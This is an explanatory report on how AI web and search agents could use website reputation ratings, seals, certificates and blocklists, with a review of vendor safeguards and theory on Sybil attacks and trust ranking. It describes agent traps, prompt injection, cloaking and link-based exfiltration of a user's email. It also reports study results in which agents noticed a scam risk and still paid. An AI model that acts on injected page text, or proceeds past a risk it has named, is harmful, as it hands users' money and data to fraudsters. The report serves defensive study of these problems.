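# Website Reputation Ratings and Certificates as Read by AI Agents

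## What a website rating is and how an AI agent would use one

A website rating is a judgement of a website by somebody other than its owner. It may be a score, an entry on a list of dangerous addresses, a badge of approval or a certificate. The rater may be a company, a crowd, a browser maker or a public body. Most people see ratings without looking for them, for instance when a browser shows a red warning page instead of the site they wanted. AI systems could read ratings too. Web agents open web pages and act on them for a user, for example by buying something or filling in a form. Search agents search the web, read the results and give the user an answer or a recommendation. Both have to decide which websites to trust, often while the user is doing something else.

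A user might ask a web agent to buy a television on a wheeled stand. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a Google search in which the top sponsored result for such a product opened a page that, after about a second, redirected the visitor to a shop at another address. The shop used the name of the supermarket chain ALDI, which sells no such television, and counters on the page showed stock running low. The contact page described the business as a "Trusted Store" and displayed four certifications, none of which had an issuer. Such badges are called trust seals. A genuine seal means that a certifier has approved the site. Certifiers are raters that check websites or firms against a standard, usually for a fee. The agent has to work out whether a seal is genuine and, if so, how much to rely on it.

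Agents do not always manage this alone. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents running on six language models to do ordinary errands on them. Depending on the model, the agents made the payment or took some other harmful final step in 11 to 35 percent of cases. These figures do not measure the odds of fraud on the open web, because the experimenters started each agent on the scam site and made sure a sign of fraud appeared before the last click. But the agents that paid did so even though the sign had appeared, which is a reason to also consult a source outside the page.

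### What the agent has in front of it

*Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for web developers by Kulikowski and More, lists three ways an agent can take in a page. It can look at a screenshot with a vision model, read the HTML (the code from which the browser draws the page), or read the accessibility tree, a condensed outline of the page's buttons, links and fields that browsers produce for screen readers. Modern agents combine these methods. In the *ScamWorld* experiment, each agent received a screenshot of the visible part of the page, the page's address, and a flat list of entries from the accessibility tree.

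A trust seal appears as a small picture in a screenshot and as an image with a label in the accessibility tree, and the shop's own developer wrote that label. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page advises site owners to add descriptive labels because the agent in the company's Atlas browser uses them to interpret pages. This is sensible advice for an honest shop, but a dishonest shop can follow it too. Agents may also differ in whether they notice the seal. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains that an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll to find an item lower on the page, while one that reads the code or the accessibility tree may have the item from the start.

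The address is harder to fake, since a shop can choose its domain name but cannot display someone else's in the browser's address bar. It is still weak evidence. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples of a language model guessing a site's credibility from its name. For the domain "migrationcenter", the model guessed that the site specialised in UK immigration and treated this as a possible sign of credibility. Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources, rates that domain low in credibility. In *ScamWorld*, hiding the address from the agents made little difference to how often scams deceived them, and sites with a plausible domain under their own brand deceived agents more often than other sites did.

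A search agent may have less information about a site. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, the model receives each result's address, title, date of last update and content, but no field for trustworthiness. A developer can, however, supply either a list of domains to allow or a list to block, and could use ratings to compile it.

### Kinds of rating

Seven kinds of rating are used widely enough that an agent could plausibly consult them. The payment arrangements below are typical, but some raters use different ones.

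| Kind | Who issues it | Who usually pays | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation score | A security or scam-checking company, such as ScamAdviser | Businesses that buy the data; advertisers | This domain's past behaviour, technical traits and reports add up to this number or grade |
| Blocklist | A browser maker, security company or volunteer group; Google Safe Browsing is the best known | The issuer, or customers of its security products | Somebody found phishing, malware or fraud at this address |
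| Trust seal | A certifier | The website that displays it | The site or firm met the certifier's standard when the certifier checked |
| Domain certificate | A certificate authority, such as Let's Encrypt | The site owner, or sponsors where the certificate is free | The applicant controlled this domain name |
| Crowd rating | A review platform, such as Trustpilot | Businesses that subscribe to the platform's tools | People who posted reviews gave this average opinion |
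| Popularity list | A web-measurement company or research group | The issuer, its customers or research funders | Many people visit this site, or many other sites link to it |
| News-source credibility grade | Editors or reviewers, such as Media Bias/Fact Check | Readers, advertisers or firms that license the grades | This outlet's reporting meets certain standards of accuracy and sourcing |

Only some of these claims are about honesty. A popular site may treat people unfairly, and a newspaper that reports carefully may still run a bad shop. A site may also be missing from a blocklist only because nobody has caught it yet. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing websites, with an average delay of 4.5 days.

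The domain certificate is the easiest to misread, because it comes with the padlock that browsers long displayed and that many people took as a mark of safety. Before issuing one, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name. The certificate then lets the browser encrypt the connection and confirm that it has reached that domain. A thief can therefore get a certificate for a domain he has registered. Aas (2015), the executive director of the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, argued that certificate authorities "Make Poor Content Watchdogs" and doubted that the issuing of certificates was the right level at which to police phishing. Extended Validation (EV) certificates, a more expensive type, also establish which legal entity is behind a site. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, the industry's rules for them, list this identification and encryption as the primary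 purposes, and help against phishing and fraud as a secondary one. An early MozillaWiki page on the subject states that "EV does not mean 'secure' or 'safe'." An identified company can still cheat its customers, although they will know whom to sue.

Rating the agents themselves is different from rating websites. *TrustFlow* (2026) gives agents a reputation built from their dealings, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents identify themselves to websites.

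### On-page signals and independent lookups

The same rating can be nearly worthless or quite useful depending on how it reaches the agent. An on-page signal is a claim of trustworthiness that the website displays, such as a seal, a row of stars, or a line saying that some authority has verified the business. Copying a seal takes a few seconds, and the copy is identical to the original. An independent lookup is a query about the domain the agent is visiting, which the agent sends directly to the rater, so the website is not involved in the reply.

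Some seals link to a page that confirms the approval. The shop supplies the link, though, and can point it to a fake confirmation page, so the link is useful only if the agent already knows the certifier's real address and compares the two. Domain certificates solve this problem with cryptography. The website's server supplies the certificate, but an authority has signed it, and the browser checks the signature against a list of authorities it already holds. A shop cannot produce that signature itself, even if it draws a padlock on its page. An agent that sees only a screenshot, an address and a list of page elements will not see the certificate's details unless the software around it passes them on.

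A lookup also has weaknesses. The agent must ask about the right domain, and in the ALDI case the address in the advertisement was not the shop's address. The agent must also reach the real rater, and if it searches the web for one, it can land on a fake. The rater also learns from the query which shop the user is visiting, so a rater that serves millions of agents would learn a lot about where their users shop.

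An AI agent may not look up a website's rating even when it is allowed to. In one variant of the *ScamWorld* experiment, Wu and colleagues gave two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash, explicit permission to consult other websites, including a search engine and a few website-verification services. Neither model did so in 100 episodes. The test was small and only gave permission, and an instruction to check every shop might have worked better. Still, the result suggests that lookups will happen reliably only if developers build them into the software rather than leave them to the model.

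### From evidence to the agent's decision

Between a website's conduct and an agent's decision lie several steps, and an attacker needs to break only one of them.

A rater first gathers evidence by scanning pages, noting the domain's age, collecting complaints or counting votes. A fraudster can evade a scan by cloaking, in which the server recognises the rater's scanner and shows it a harmless page. One party can also manipulate votes through a Sybil attack, by posing as many voters. Some checks happen too early to catch fraud. At the time of an older analysis by Netcraft, an internet security company, Let's Encrypt's policy was to check applicants against Google's Safe Browsing blocklist. Netcraft pointed out that a site would probably obtain its certificate before anyone had uploaded the phishing page, so the check would find nothing.

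Next the rater turns the evidence into a verdict. It decides what counts as bad conduct, how heavily to weigh an old offence and what to assume about a site it has never seen. Commercial pressure can influence these decisions, because a certifier that depends on fees from shops has a reason to pass them. The shops most eager for a seal may also be the ones that most need to look respectable. Economists have modelled both problems.

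The verdict then reaches the agent by one of the routes described above. Even an honest rater's verdict can arrive late or be out of date if the agent's software keeps a stored copy of the list. If the software treats no reply from the rater as approval, an attacker can in effect obtain a good rating by interrupting the connection to the rater.

Depending on its rule, the agent can block the site, warn the user, weigh the rating with everything else it has read, or ignore it. Blocking is the hardest rule to persuade an agent to abandon, but it also makes the rater's mistakes more harmful. If the rating is a number, someone must also choose a cut-off. In *LOKI*, Paudel and Stringhini (2025) took the scam websites their detection system had found and looked up their scores on ScamAdviser, which rates sites from 0 to 100. Following earlier research, they used 85 as the threshold for a benign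 site, and about 62 percent of the scam sites scored below it. An agent that blocked sites below that threshold would have missed about 38 percent of the scams, unless some of those sites were legitimate and the detection system had misjudged them. Raising the threshold would catch more scams but also block more legitimate sites.

The *ScamWorld* results give some grounds for doubting that agents should weigh a rating rather than block sites based on it, though weighing is often more reasonable for a person. In 220 of the 492 episodes in which a scam succeeded, the agent had named a risk specific to the site and then carried on, and many agents gave the user's original request as their reason. If an agent can write down that a deposit is going to a private individual and then pay it, a middling reputation score may not stop it either. Weighing also lets the site's operator influence the decision,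 since the model reads the site's text alongside the rating. Warnings had more effect. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying, successful scams fell by 24 percentage points across three models, while completed errands on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. That sentence was a general caution rather than a verdict on a particular site, so its effect is only a rough guide to what a rating would do.

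Finally, a shop with a bad rating needs a way to find out about it, see the evidence and appeal to have the rating corrected. Agents make it harder for the shop to find out. A customer who sees a browser warning may write to the shop about it, but an agent can move on to the next seller without telling the shop, which sees only that orders have dropped. An appeal process is also open to abuse, since a fraudster can clean up a site just for the review and a competitor can keep a rater busy with false complaints.

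### The DeepMind proposal

In March 2026, *AI Agent Traps*, a paper by Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggested ratings specifically to protect agents. The paper mainly catalogues attacks, which it calls agent traps: content placed in a web page or other resource to misdirect or exploit an agent that reads it, such as an instruction in text too faint for a person to see. It sorts these traps into six classes and then briefly discusses defences. For "the open, unvalidated web", it suggests that reputation systems "could be deployed to score domain reliability based on historical data" about which domains have hosted malicious content.

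That is one sentence in a long paper, which carries a notice that it gives its authors' personal views. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, a press account, reported the sentence as a call for reputation systems, which is a little stronger than the original wording. The sentence does specify that ratings would apply to domains and be based on each domain's record. Nearby, the paper proposes filters that would judge a source's credibility before its content reaches the model, and such a filter could use a reputation score. The paper also suggests standards by which websites would declare which content is meant for AI. Without outside verification, such a declaration would be an on-page signal.

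Franklin and colleagues leave most of the scheme unspecified. They do not say who would rate websites, who would pay for the ratings, how bad a score must be before an agent avoids the site, or how the owner of a wrongly marked domain would get the mark removed. They also do not explain how a score would withstand two attacks in their own catalogue. In the first, web servers identify visiting agents and serve them a different page, which a rater would never see if its scanner did not pass for an agent. The second is the Sybil attack, which they call particularly potent against systems that rely on crowd-sourced data. Those systems would include any score built on user reports.

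Another question is what the record should cover. Hidden instructions and malware are clearly malicious content, but a shop that takes the money and sends nothing may host none, so a score based only on hosting history could rate it as clean. Large platforms are also hard to rate, because one domain can hold millions of pages by different people, and a single score has to cover both the malicious pages and the harmless ones.

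New domains are the hardest case for any score based on history, because they have none. The fake ALDI shop used a throwaway domain, which a fraudster can abandon and replace. If the rater scores new domains leniently, the fraudster gets a clean record with each new name. Marking new domains down forces the fraudster to wait or buy an old domain, but it also lowers the ratings of honest shops that opened recently.

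## What agent makers and rating services do now, from their own documents

The companies that make web agents use only a few kinds of ratings. In documents from 2025 and 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the browser maker Brave describe blocklists, lists of approved sites and checks on the exact address an agent wants to open. None of the documents describes an agent looking up a trust seal, a customer rating or a numerical reputation score.

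### Blocklists

The simplest arrangement is a blocklist that the browser enforces. Brave describes one on its help page for AI browsing, an experimental agent available only in a test version of its browser. The agent cannot open pages that Safe Browsing has flagged or pages without HTTPS. HTTPS is the encrypted connection that a domain certificate makes possible, and a dishonest shop can use it too.

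Microsoft uses its own blocklist, SmartScreen. According to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), SmartScreen blocks suspicious or bad sites while Copilot, the company's AI assistant, controls the Edge browser, and the agent cannot get past the block page. After Microsoft confirms that a site is a scam, SmartScreen can block it for all Edge users within minutes.

Microsoft keeps a separate blocklist of sites that are unsafe for Copilot to read, and says it can update the list within hours. A page with hidden instructions for AI may be harmless to a human visitor, so an ordinary scam list might leave it out. Of the ratings these companies describe, this list is closest to the DeepMind suggestion of scoring domains by the malicious content they have hosted. Microsoft does not explain how it chooses sites for the list or how an owner could get a site removed.

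Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that Google's browser scans for traditional scams in real time, using Safe Browsing and an AI model on the user's device. Parker does not say whether the agent stops, asks the user or looks for another shop when a scan finds a scam. Parker does say that a classifier checks every page for prompt injection, in which text on a page tries to give the agent instructions, and stops the agent from acting on content that it judges to be an attack.

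In October 2026, Google added a softer warning to Safe Browsing, which makes it harder to decide what an agent should do. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, reports that Chrome now separates "dangerous" sites, where Google is confident of the harm, from "suspicious" ones, which resemble known malicious sites. The change applies to users of Enhanced Protection, an optional mode that had more than a billion users at Google's last count in 2025. Dangerous sites still get the full-page red warning. The softer warning lets Google flag pages it previously lacked the evidence to flag.

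Google wrote that the new design helps users "make the best choice for themselves based on the context". Somebody who has bought from the shop before can do that, but an agent's developer has to choose a rule in advance. An agent that avoids every suspicious site will reject some honest shops, and one that ignores the softer warning gains nothing from it. Rijo points out that an ordinary sales page with a countdown timer could share surface features with a scam page. Google's announcement did not give thresholds, list the patterns that trigger a warning, or describe how a site owner would learn of a mistaken verdict or have it reviewed.

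### Approved sites and sensitive categories

A list of approved sites is stricter than a blocklist, which lets the agent visit any site that nobody has reported. By default, the agent in Microsoft's October 2025 preview could work only on a curated list of sites unless the user approved another. Microsoft's current help page, *Browse with Copilot*, describes the sites that need no approval as "popular, commonly trusted websites". On less common sites, the agent asks for permission in the chat, and the user can allow it once, allow it always or cancel. A stricter setting makes the agent ask about every site, and a lighter one, which Microsoft labels the least secure, lets it act on most sites without asking.

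Microsoft does not explain in either document how it chooses the approved sites or how a shop could apply. Popularity seems to count for a lot, which favours large shops. A small honest shop and a week-old scam would both lead to the same question in the chat, and the user may know no more about either shop than the agent does.

Approved lists suit employers better, because an employer knows which websites its staff need. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) describes an agent restricted to approved sites and recommends starting with a short list. Anthropic lets administrators set similar limits in its browser extension, Claude in Chrome. A person shopping for a television cannot easily write such a list beforehand, because finding a shop is part of the task.

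Several companies also sort sites by subject. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, its agent cannot open adult sites or known sources of pirated content, and it asks permission before opening financial sites. Anthropic says it has probably missed some sites in these categories and asks users to report them. Copilot blocks adult and gambling sites. Chrome's agent checks a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and asks the user before opening one. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, its browser agent pauses on some sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching.

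These categories have little to do with honesty. A bank is on a sensitive list because a mistake there could be expensive, even if the bank is trustworthy. A fraudulent furniture shop falls into none of the categories.

Anthropic mostly leaves it to the user or Claude to judge whether a website is safe to use. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the manual mode, Claude draws up a plan naming the websites it will use and must ask again before using any others. In the automatic mode, Claude reviews each of its own actions for signs of danger, such as data theft or prompt injection, and blocks those it considers unsafe. In the third mode, nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic names no outside rater for any of these modes. It advises users to give an agent standing permission only on sites they "completely trust", and it forbids downloads from "untrusted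 sources" without defining the term.

Under the same guide, Claude may not make purchases in any mode. This probably protects against fake shops better than any of the lists, but the user then has to make the payment and can still fall for the scam.

### Checks on the address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on individual web addresses, which is narrower than a check on a site's reputation. It guards against a malicious page that could persuade an agent to open an address on the attacker's server with the user's email address added to the end. The attacker could then read the email address in the server's log. Before the agent opens an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in an index of public pages, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent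 opens it, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If not, the software tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the mechanism also applies to navigation in Atlas and to Deep Research, the company's research agent.

OpenAI considered letting agents open links only to well-known websites, but found this insufficient for two reasons. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, and people who see too many start clicking through without reading. Both objections also apply to ratings. An agent that looks up ratings would have to repeat the lookup after every redirect, such as the one in the fake ALDI case.

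OpenAI says its check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or protect the user from social engineering, so passing it is not the same as receiving a good rating. The crawler can record a fake shop's front page as easily as a real one's.

Google also restricts the addresses its model generates to known, public ones. Before Chrome opens a new site, a separate model judges whether the site is relevant to the user's task. This model does not see the page's content, so text on the page cannot manipulate it directly. The check is a sensible defence against an agent that has been manipulated into visiting an unrelated site, but a fake television shop could still pass it when the user wants to buy a television.

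Most of these measures guard against a page that takes control of the agent or steals data. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08 percent in internal prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with the extension's current safeguards. Chrome and Copilot's main protection against a shop that fails to deliver is asking the user before a purchase.

### How commercial reputation services grade sites

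Companies that buy security software already use finer grades than "blocked" and "not blocked". Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, sorts websites and IP addresses (the numerical addresses of servers) into five levels, plus one for sites it cannot judge.

| Level | Talos's earlier verdict | What Talos has observed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Good | Behaviour that indicates exceptional safety |
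| Favorable | Neutral | Behaviour that indicates some safety |
| Neutral | Neutral | Nothing either good or bad, after an evaluation |
| Questionable | Neutral | Behaviour that may be risky or undesirable |
| Untrusted | Poor | Exceptionally bad, malicious or undesirable behaviour |
| Unknown | Unknown | Too little to reach a verdict, or no evaluation yet |

Talos requires substantial positive evidence over time before it calls a site trusted, so most websites have neutral reputations, and Talos does not recommend blocking them. An agent comparing two small shops will often find that both are neutral, so the rating will not help it choose. An agent restricted to trusted sites would be unable to use most websites. The new levels separate questionable sites from favorable ones, but software still using the older verdicts would miss that distinction.

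An honest shop can also get a bad level through its hosting. Talos warns that a site whose IP address changes frequently can become untrusted if one of those addresses once hosted malicious content. It advises owners to use dedicated addresses and make sure they control everything on the site. Small shops often share a server with strangers, so they may find this advice harder to follow than large shops.

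An owner who disagrees with a level can file a ticket, and Talos will investigate. Users can also report malicious activity, and Talos reviews those reports before deciding whether to change the level. Without that review, a shop could damage a competitor just by reporting it. On this page, Talos gives no deadline for its investigations and describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

Trend Micro, another security company, computes a score from factors such as a website's age, past changes in its location and signs of suspicious activity from malware analysis. Software on the customer's computer requests the score when somebody tries to open a site. The customer's policy determines whether the software blocks the site, so two customers can treat the same score differently. On the page for customers that describes the score, Trend Micro does not explain how a website's owner could contest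 it.

Either service could in principle supply an agent with an independent lookup, although the inputs suit malware better than dishonest trading.

### Certifiers and news graders that address AI systems

Trusted Shops, a German certifier of online shops, has begun to sell its services with AI in mind. Its main product is a trustmark, a seal for shops that meet its criteria, which include an average customer rating of at least 4.0 stars. Its browser extension shows human shoppers which shops in their Google results carry the mark, a form of independent lookup.

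On a help page for its customers, Trusted Shops says that AI systems cannot always reliably recognise the seal on a website, so it supplies them with machine-readable data about each shop, including the trustmark, the average rating and the number of reviews. An agent makes an independent lookup only if it gets this data from the certifier's server, because data in the code of the shop's page is still an on-page signal.

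The company's marketing is more confident. Trusted Shops' *Gaining AI Trust* (2026) describes the seal as a strong signal to AI crawlers and claims that AI systems leave out shops without validated security features when a user asks where to buy safely. It cites no test of either claim. The article also advises shops to link their certificates prominently and put their star ratings into the code of their pages. Trusted Shops' *AI ready. Automatic. The Trustbadge AI+* promises that a new version of the company's badge will help AI classify a shop as authentic and trustworthy. These are sales claims, and the help page gives a reason to doubt the claim about the seal.

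The new badge also has a feature to counter forgery. A shopper can ask the website to prove that it is genuine, and a real member shop displays a secret that belongs to that shopper. Someone who only copied the seal's image does not know the secret. Trusted Shops describes this as a tool for human shoppers. An agent would need the user's secret to recognise it, and giving a secret to a model that reads hostile pages creates a new risk.

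Shops can also use Trusted Shops' free *AI Trust Audit*, which fetches a site from outside, runs more than 70 checks and produces an "AI Trust Score". The checks draw on Safe Browsing, domain registration records, review platforms, mentions on Reddit and Trusted Shops' own data, so the company scores shops partly on information from a service it sells to them. Trusted Shops says the score covers technical and content-related factors as well as trust-related ones, so a shop might raise its score by tidying its code.

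AI companies can license grades of news sources. NewsGuard, an American company in dispute with the US government over its ratings, has journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors. It offers the scores to AI developers and advertisers. Under the Journalism Trust Initiative, started by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, a news outlet discloses its ownership and editorial procedures according to a common standard, and an outside auditor can then certify it. Both schemes judge how an outlet operates, so they are only a rough guide to any single article. A developer's licence to use the grades does not prove that its model's answers depend on them.

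### Agent-readiness scores

A different kind of score measures whether an agent can use a website. *Is Agentic*, a tool from the web hosting company Vercel, grades sites from 0 to 100. Most of the score comes from basic checks, such as whether the server sends the page's content directly, whether the page has a clear structure and whether an agent can recover from errors. Other checks apply only to sites with features such as a developer interface or a shop. On the tool's front page, its own site scores 100, openai.com 61 and reddit.com 19.

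Google has added similar checks to Lighthouse, its tool for auditing web pages. Google's *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* introduces them as a way to find out how agent-friendly a site is. According to Google's *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring*, they test whether buttons and fields have proper labels, whether the layout shifts as the page loads, and whether the site offers llms.txt, a summary written for language models. They don't test whether the site is honest. The domain example.com, a placeholder for use in documentation that sells nothing, passes with a score of two out of two, according to DebugBear's *Lighthouse Agentic Browsing*, a guide from a company that sells website monitoring.

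Vercel states that security, legal compliance and business quality each need a separate review. An agent could miss that caveat because Vercel makes its reports easy for software to retrieve, with a compact text version and a public interface that needs no password. An agent looking for a score for an unfamiliar shop may find Vercel's more easily than a real trust rating.

An agent that used readiness to decide whom to trust would help fraudsters. A fraudster who builds a site for agents wants them to reach the payment page easily, so the site will have clean code, labelled buttons and a stable layout. An honest shop with twenty-year-old software may have none of these. The agent would therefore send the user's money to the fake shop instead of the honest one, and it would favour the scams that are easiest for agents to complete.

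### Stated design and actual weight

Company documents are good evidence of what a product is supposed to do, but they can be inconsistent. Anthropic writes on its safety page that Claude asks permission before opening financial sites, but on a troubleshooting page it lists banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories that Claude may block by default. One page may be out of date, or the rule may differ between versions. Other documents are too vague to check. OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas* refers to security checks that help detect "uncommon or risky sites", but OpenAI does not identify the list or rater that the checks use.

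Brave and Microsoft describe browsers that enforce a rating. If the software works as described, the agent cannot open a listed site, regardless of the model's own assessment. When a model instead reads a seal or star average along with everything else on a page, product documents cannot establish how much the seal or rating affects the agent's decision.

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found in its *Study of 800K AI Responses* that AI answers cited Trustpilot more often than any other review site. ChatGPT cited it at a rate of 57.9 percent for the prompts the agency analysed. Citation counts do not show whether ratings influence a model's choice, since a model can choose a shop because it is famous and then cite Trustpilot in support. To measure a rating's influence, a researcher has to change the rating, keep the rest of the page the same, and see whether the agent chooses differently.

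## What theory says about gaming, paid certifiers and shared ratings

If agents prefer shops with good ratings, a good rating is worth money, and some owners will try to get one without earning it. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how owners might do this, when a certifier would help them, and what happens when many buyers rely on the same rater. Each result depends on its model's assumptions, so it is useful for website ratings only if those assumptions roughly fit the web. The models cannot show how often web shops cheat.

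### Cheap new names

A fraudster with a bad record can register another domain for a few dollars and start again. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated what this freedom costs everybody else. (The final version of the paper appeared in 2001.)

In their model, players pair off at random each period, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they earn 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 points, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. After each period, newcomers replace a fixed share, α, of the players. Everybody can see the full record of every name, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

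If names are permanent, cooperation is easy to maintain. Players cheat only those who broke the rules in the previous period, so breaking the rules is not worthwhile, and the average score is close to 1. This fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat, collect the 2 points and return under a new name. Threatening to punish everybody whenever anybody cheats does not work either, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, and a single mistake would end cooperation for good.

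Newcomers can, however, "pay their dues". Veterans cheat them some of the time, and they accept it because they will later be veterans themselves. Nobody then wants to throw away an established name, so reputation still works when names are easy to replace, although honest newcomers are worse off. If a share α of the players leaves in each period, the average score under this convention is about 1 − α/(2−α), which is 0.95 when a tenth leave and 0.89 when a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better when the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and α is below 0.3.

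Dues take several forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders of playing cards who made the person without a reputation send his card first. An agent could treat a new shop the same way by paying through a service that holds the money until the television arrives. Capping what an agent may spend at a new shop is another option, but in the model such slow starts are less efficient than dues, because they prevent good trades, while dues move some of the gain from newcomers to veterans.

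Charging for names is simpler, but no single fee suits everybody. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones, so a fee high enough to keep rich players honest drives poor players away. A fee high enough to deter a fraudster who expects to take $50,000 before being caught would exclude most small honest shops. A refundable bond costs honest shops less, but an authority must decide who forfeits it.

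Friedman and Resnick propose a name that a person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and issues one pseudonym for each field of activity, using encryption that prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Anyone who refuses such a name reveals that they may want to disappear. Competing intermediaries could not limit each person to one name per field unless they shared their lists of applicants, so they suggest auctioning the role to a monopolist and auditing the winner.

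The model fits ordinary shops better than professional fraudsters, because its typical player expects to stay for several periods and so values a veteran's privileges. A fraudster who plans to trade for one week doesn't value those privileges, and dues deter him only if they exceed what he can steal in that week.

### Many names at once

A fraudster can also use many names at once, for example to vote for his own shop. A rater that counts votes needs to know that different voters are different people. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that strangers on a large network cannot reliably prove this without a central authority.

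A rater can give every name a task that uses enough computing power that one computer cannot answer for many names. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still answer for a hundred names, and making the task harder would exclude the weakest honest participants. The rater must also test all the names at once, or the attacker can use the same computer for one name after another.

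Another approach is to let established members vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for him, an attacker who controls ten accepted names can admit as many more as he likes. Even an attacker with one weak computer can get ten names if a hundred honest members do their checks at different times, because he can approach them in ten groups of ten and present a different name to each group. A system designed to cope with 30 percent false names could then cope with only 3 percent dishonest participants.

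Douceur concludes that a system can do without an authority only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all are checked at the same time, and each must be vouched for by more participants than are dishonest or faulty. None of these conditions is realistic for a public website rating, where one voter may have an old phone and another a rented data centre.

Many systems that appear to have no authority depend on one indirectly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses and so relied on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses. A privacy feature for internet addresses, proposed by people unconnected with the network, would have weakened this check on identity. Likewise, a review site that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies to make numbers hard to get.

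An authority that guarantees one vote per person prevents duplicate votes, but a real customer with one account can still accept money for a good review.

### Why a rater needs a trusted starting point

Some raters look at who vouches for whom instead of counting votes. On the web, a link can serve as a way of vouching for a site. For example, three honest sites, A, B and C, might be linked so that A and B both link to C, and C links back to both. A fraudster registers three new domains, A′, B′ and C′, and links them in the same pattern. No honest site links to the copies.

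Traupman calls a rating method symmetric if relabeling the sites in the network leaves their reputations unchanged, which means the method uses only the pattern of links and ignores which site is which. Swapping the labels of the honest sites with those of their copies would not change the pattern, so a symmetric method has to give C′ the same score as C, even though the fraudster built C′ in an afternoon.

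Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric method resists Sybil attacks, apart from trivial ones such as giving every site the same score. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, adds that this holds even if the attacker can create only one extra name. The theorem does not cover a rater that also uses other evidence, such as domain age. Domain age would expose the copies at first, but the fraudster could wait until they were older.

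PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, shows how a trusted starting point helps. It models a reader who follows links at random but has a 20 percent chance at each step of jumping to a new starting point. A site's score is the share of time the reader spends there. In the original version, the reader may jump to any site, so the method is symmetric. In the personalised version, every jump returns to one trusted site. The table gives the scores for the small network under several versions.

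| Site | Jump to any site | Jump to A only | Jump to A only, after the fraudster has bought B | Lower of the scores from A and from B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 38% | 29% | 22% |
| B | 13% | 18% | 9% | 22% |
| C | 24% | 44% | 24% | 56% |
| The three copies together | 50% | 0% | 38% | 0% |

When the reader can jump anywhere, the copies receive half of the total score. When the reader always returns to A, they receive nothing, because no path leads to them. But a rater that started from A′ would give the copies the whole score and the honest sites nothing. Nobody can tell from the links alone which group is genuine, so whoever picks the starting point makes that decision. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton et al., 2018) uses the same argument with two copies of a network to prove that a ranking method without trusted sites has no resistance to spam.

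The choice of starting point also affects honest sites. A and B have identical positions in the network, but A scores more than twice as much as B when A is the starting point. An honest shop that none of the three sites links to would score zero, like the copies.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen applied the idea to the real web in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). An expert judged a small set of sites, and trust spread from the good ones along their links. According to the abstract reprinted in Search Engine Watch's *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, fewer than 200 good starting sites were enough to filter out spam from a significant fraction of the web. The method therefore needed little expert review, but those few choices affected the standing of a very large number of sites. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) points out that the starting set may not cover every topic on which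 good pages exist.

Using several trusted sites reduces this bias. Farach-Colton and colleagues study a version that calculates scores from each trusted site separately and keeps the lowest score for each page. They say Google used this version. In the small network, using both A and B gives those two sites equal scores, and the copies still score zero. They prove that this version combines strong resistance to spam with little bias on networks where a random reader's location soon depends very little on where he started. They consider such networks typical of the web. Somebody still has to choose the trusted sites, and the proof assumes that a fraudster cannot acquire any of them.

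A fraudster can acquire other sites by buying or hacking them. Suppose he buys B and makes it link to C′ instead of C. Before the purchase, B had 18 percent of the total score. Now B and the copies together have 47 percent, because readers who reach the copies stay there until their next jump. With a jump probability of 20 percent, the fraudster can get at most five times the score that the sites he acquired originally had. Farach-Colton and colleagues therefore recommend that the rater watch most closely the sites whose purchase would gain a spammer the most.

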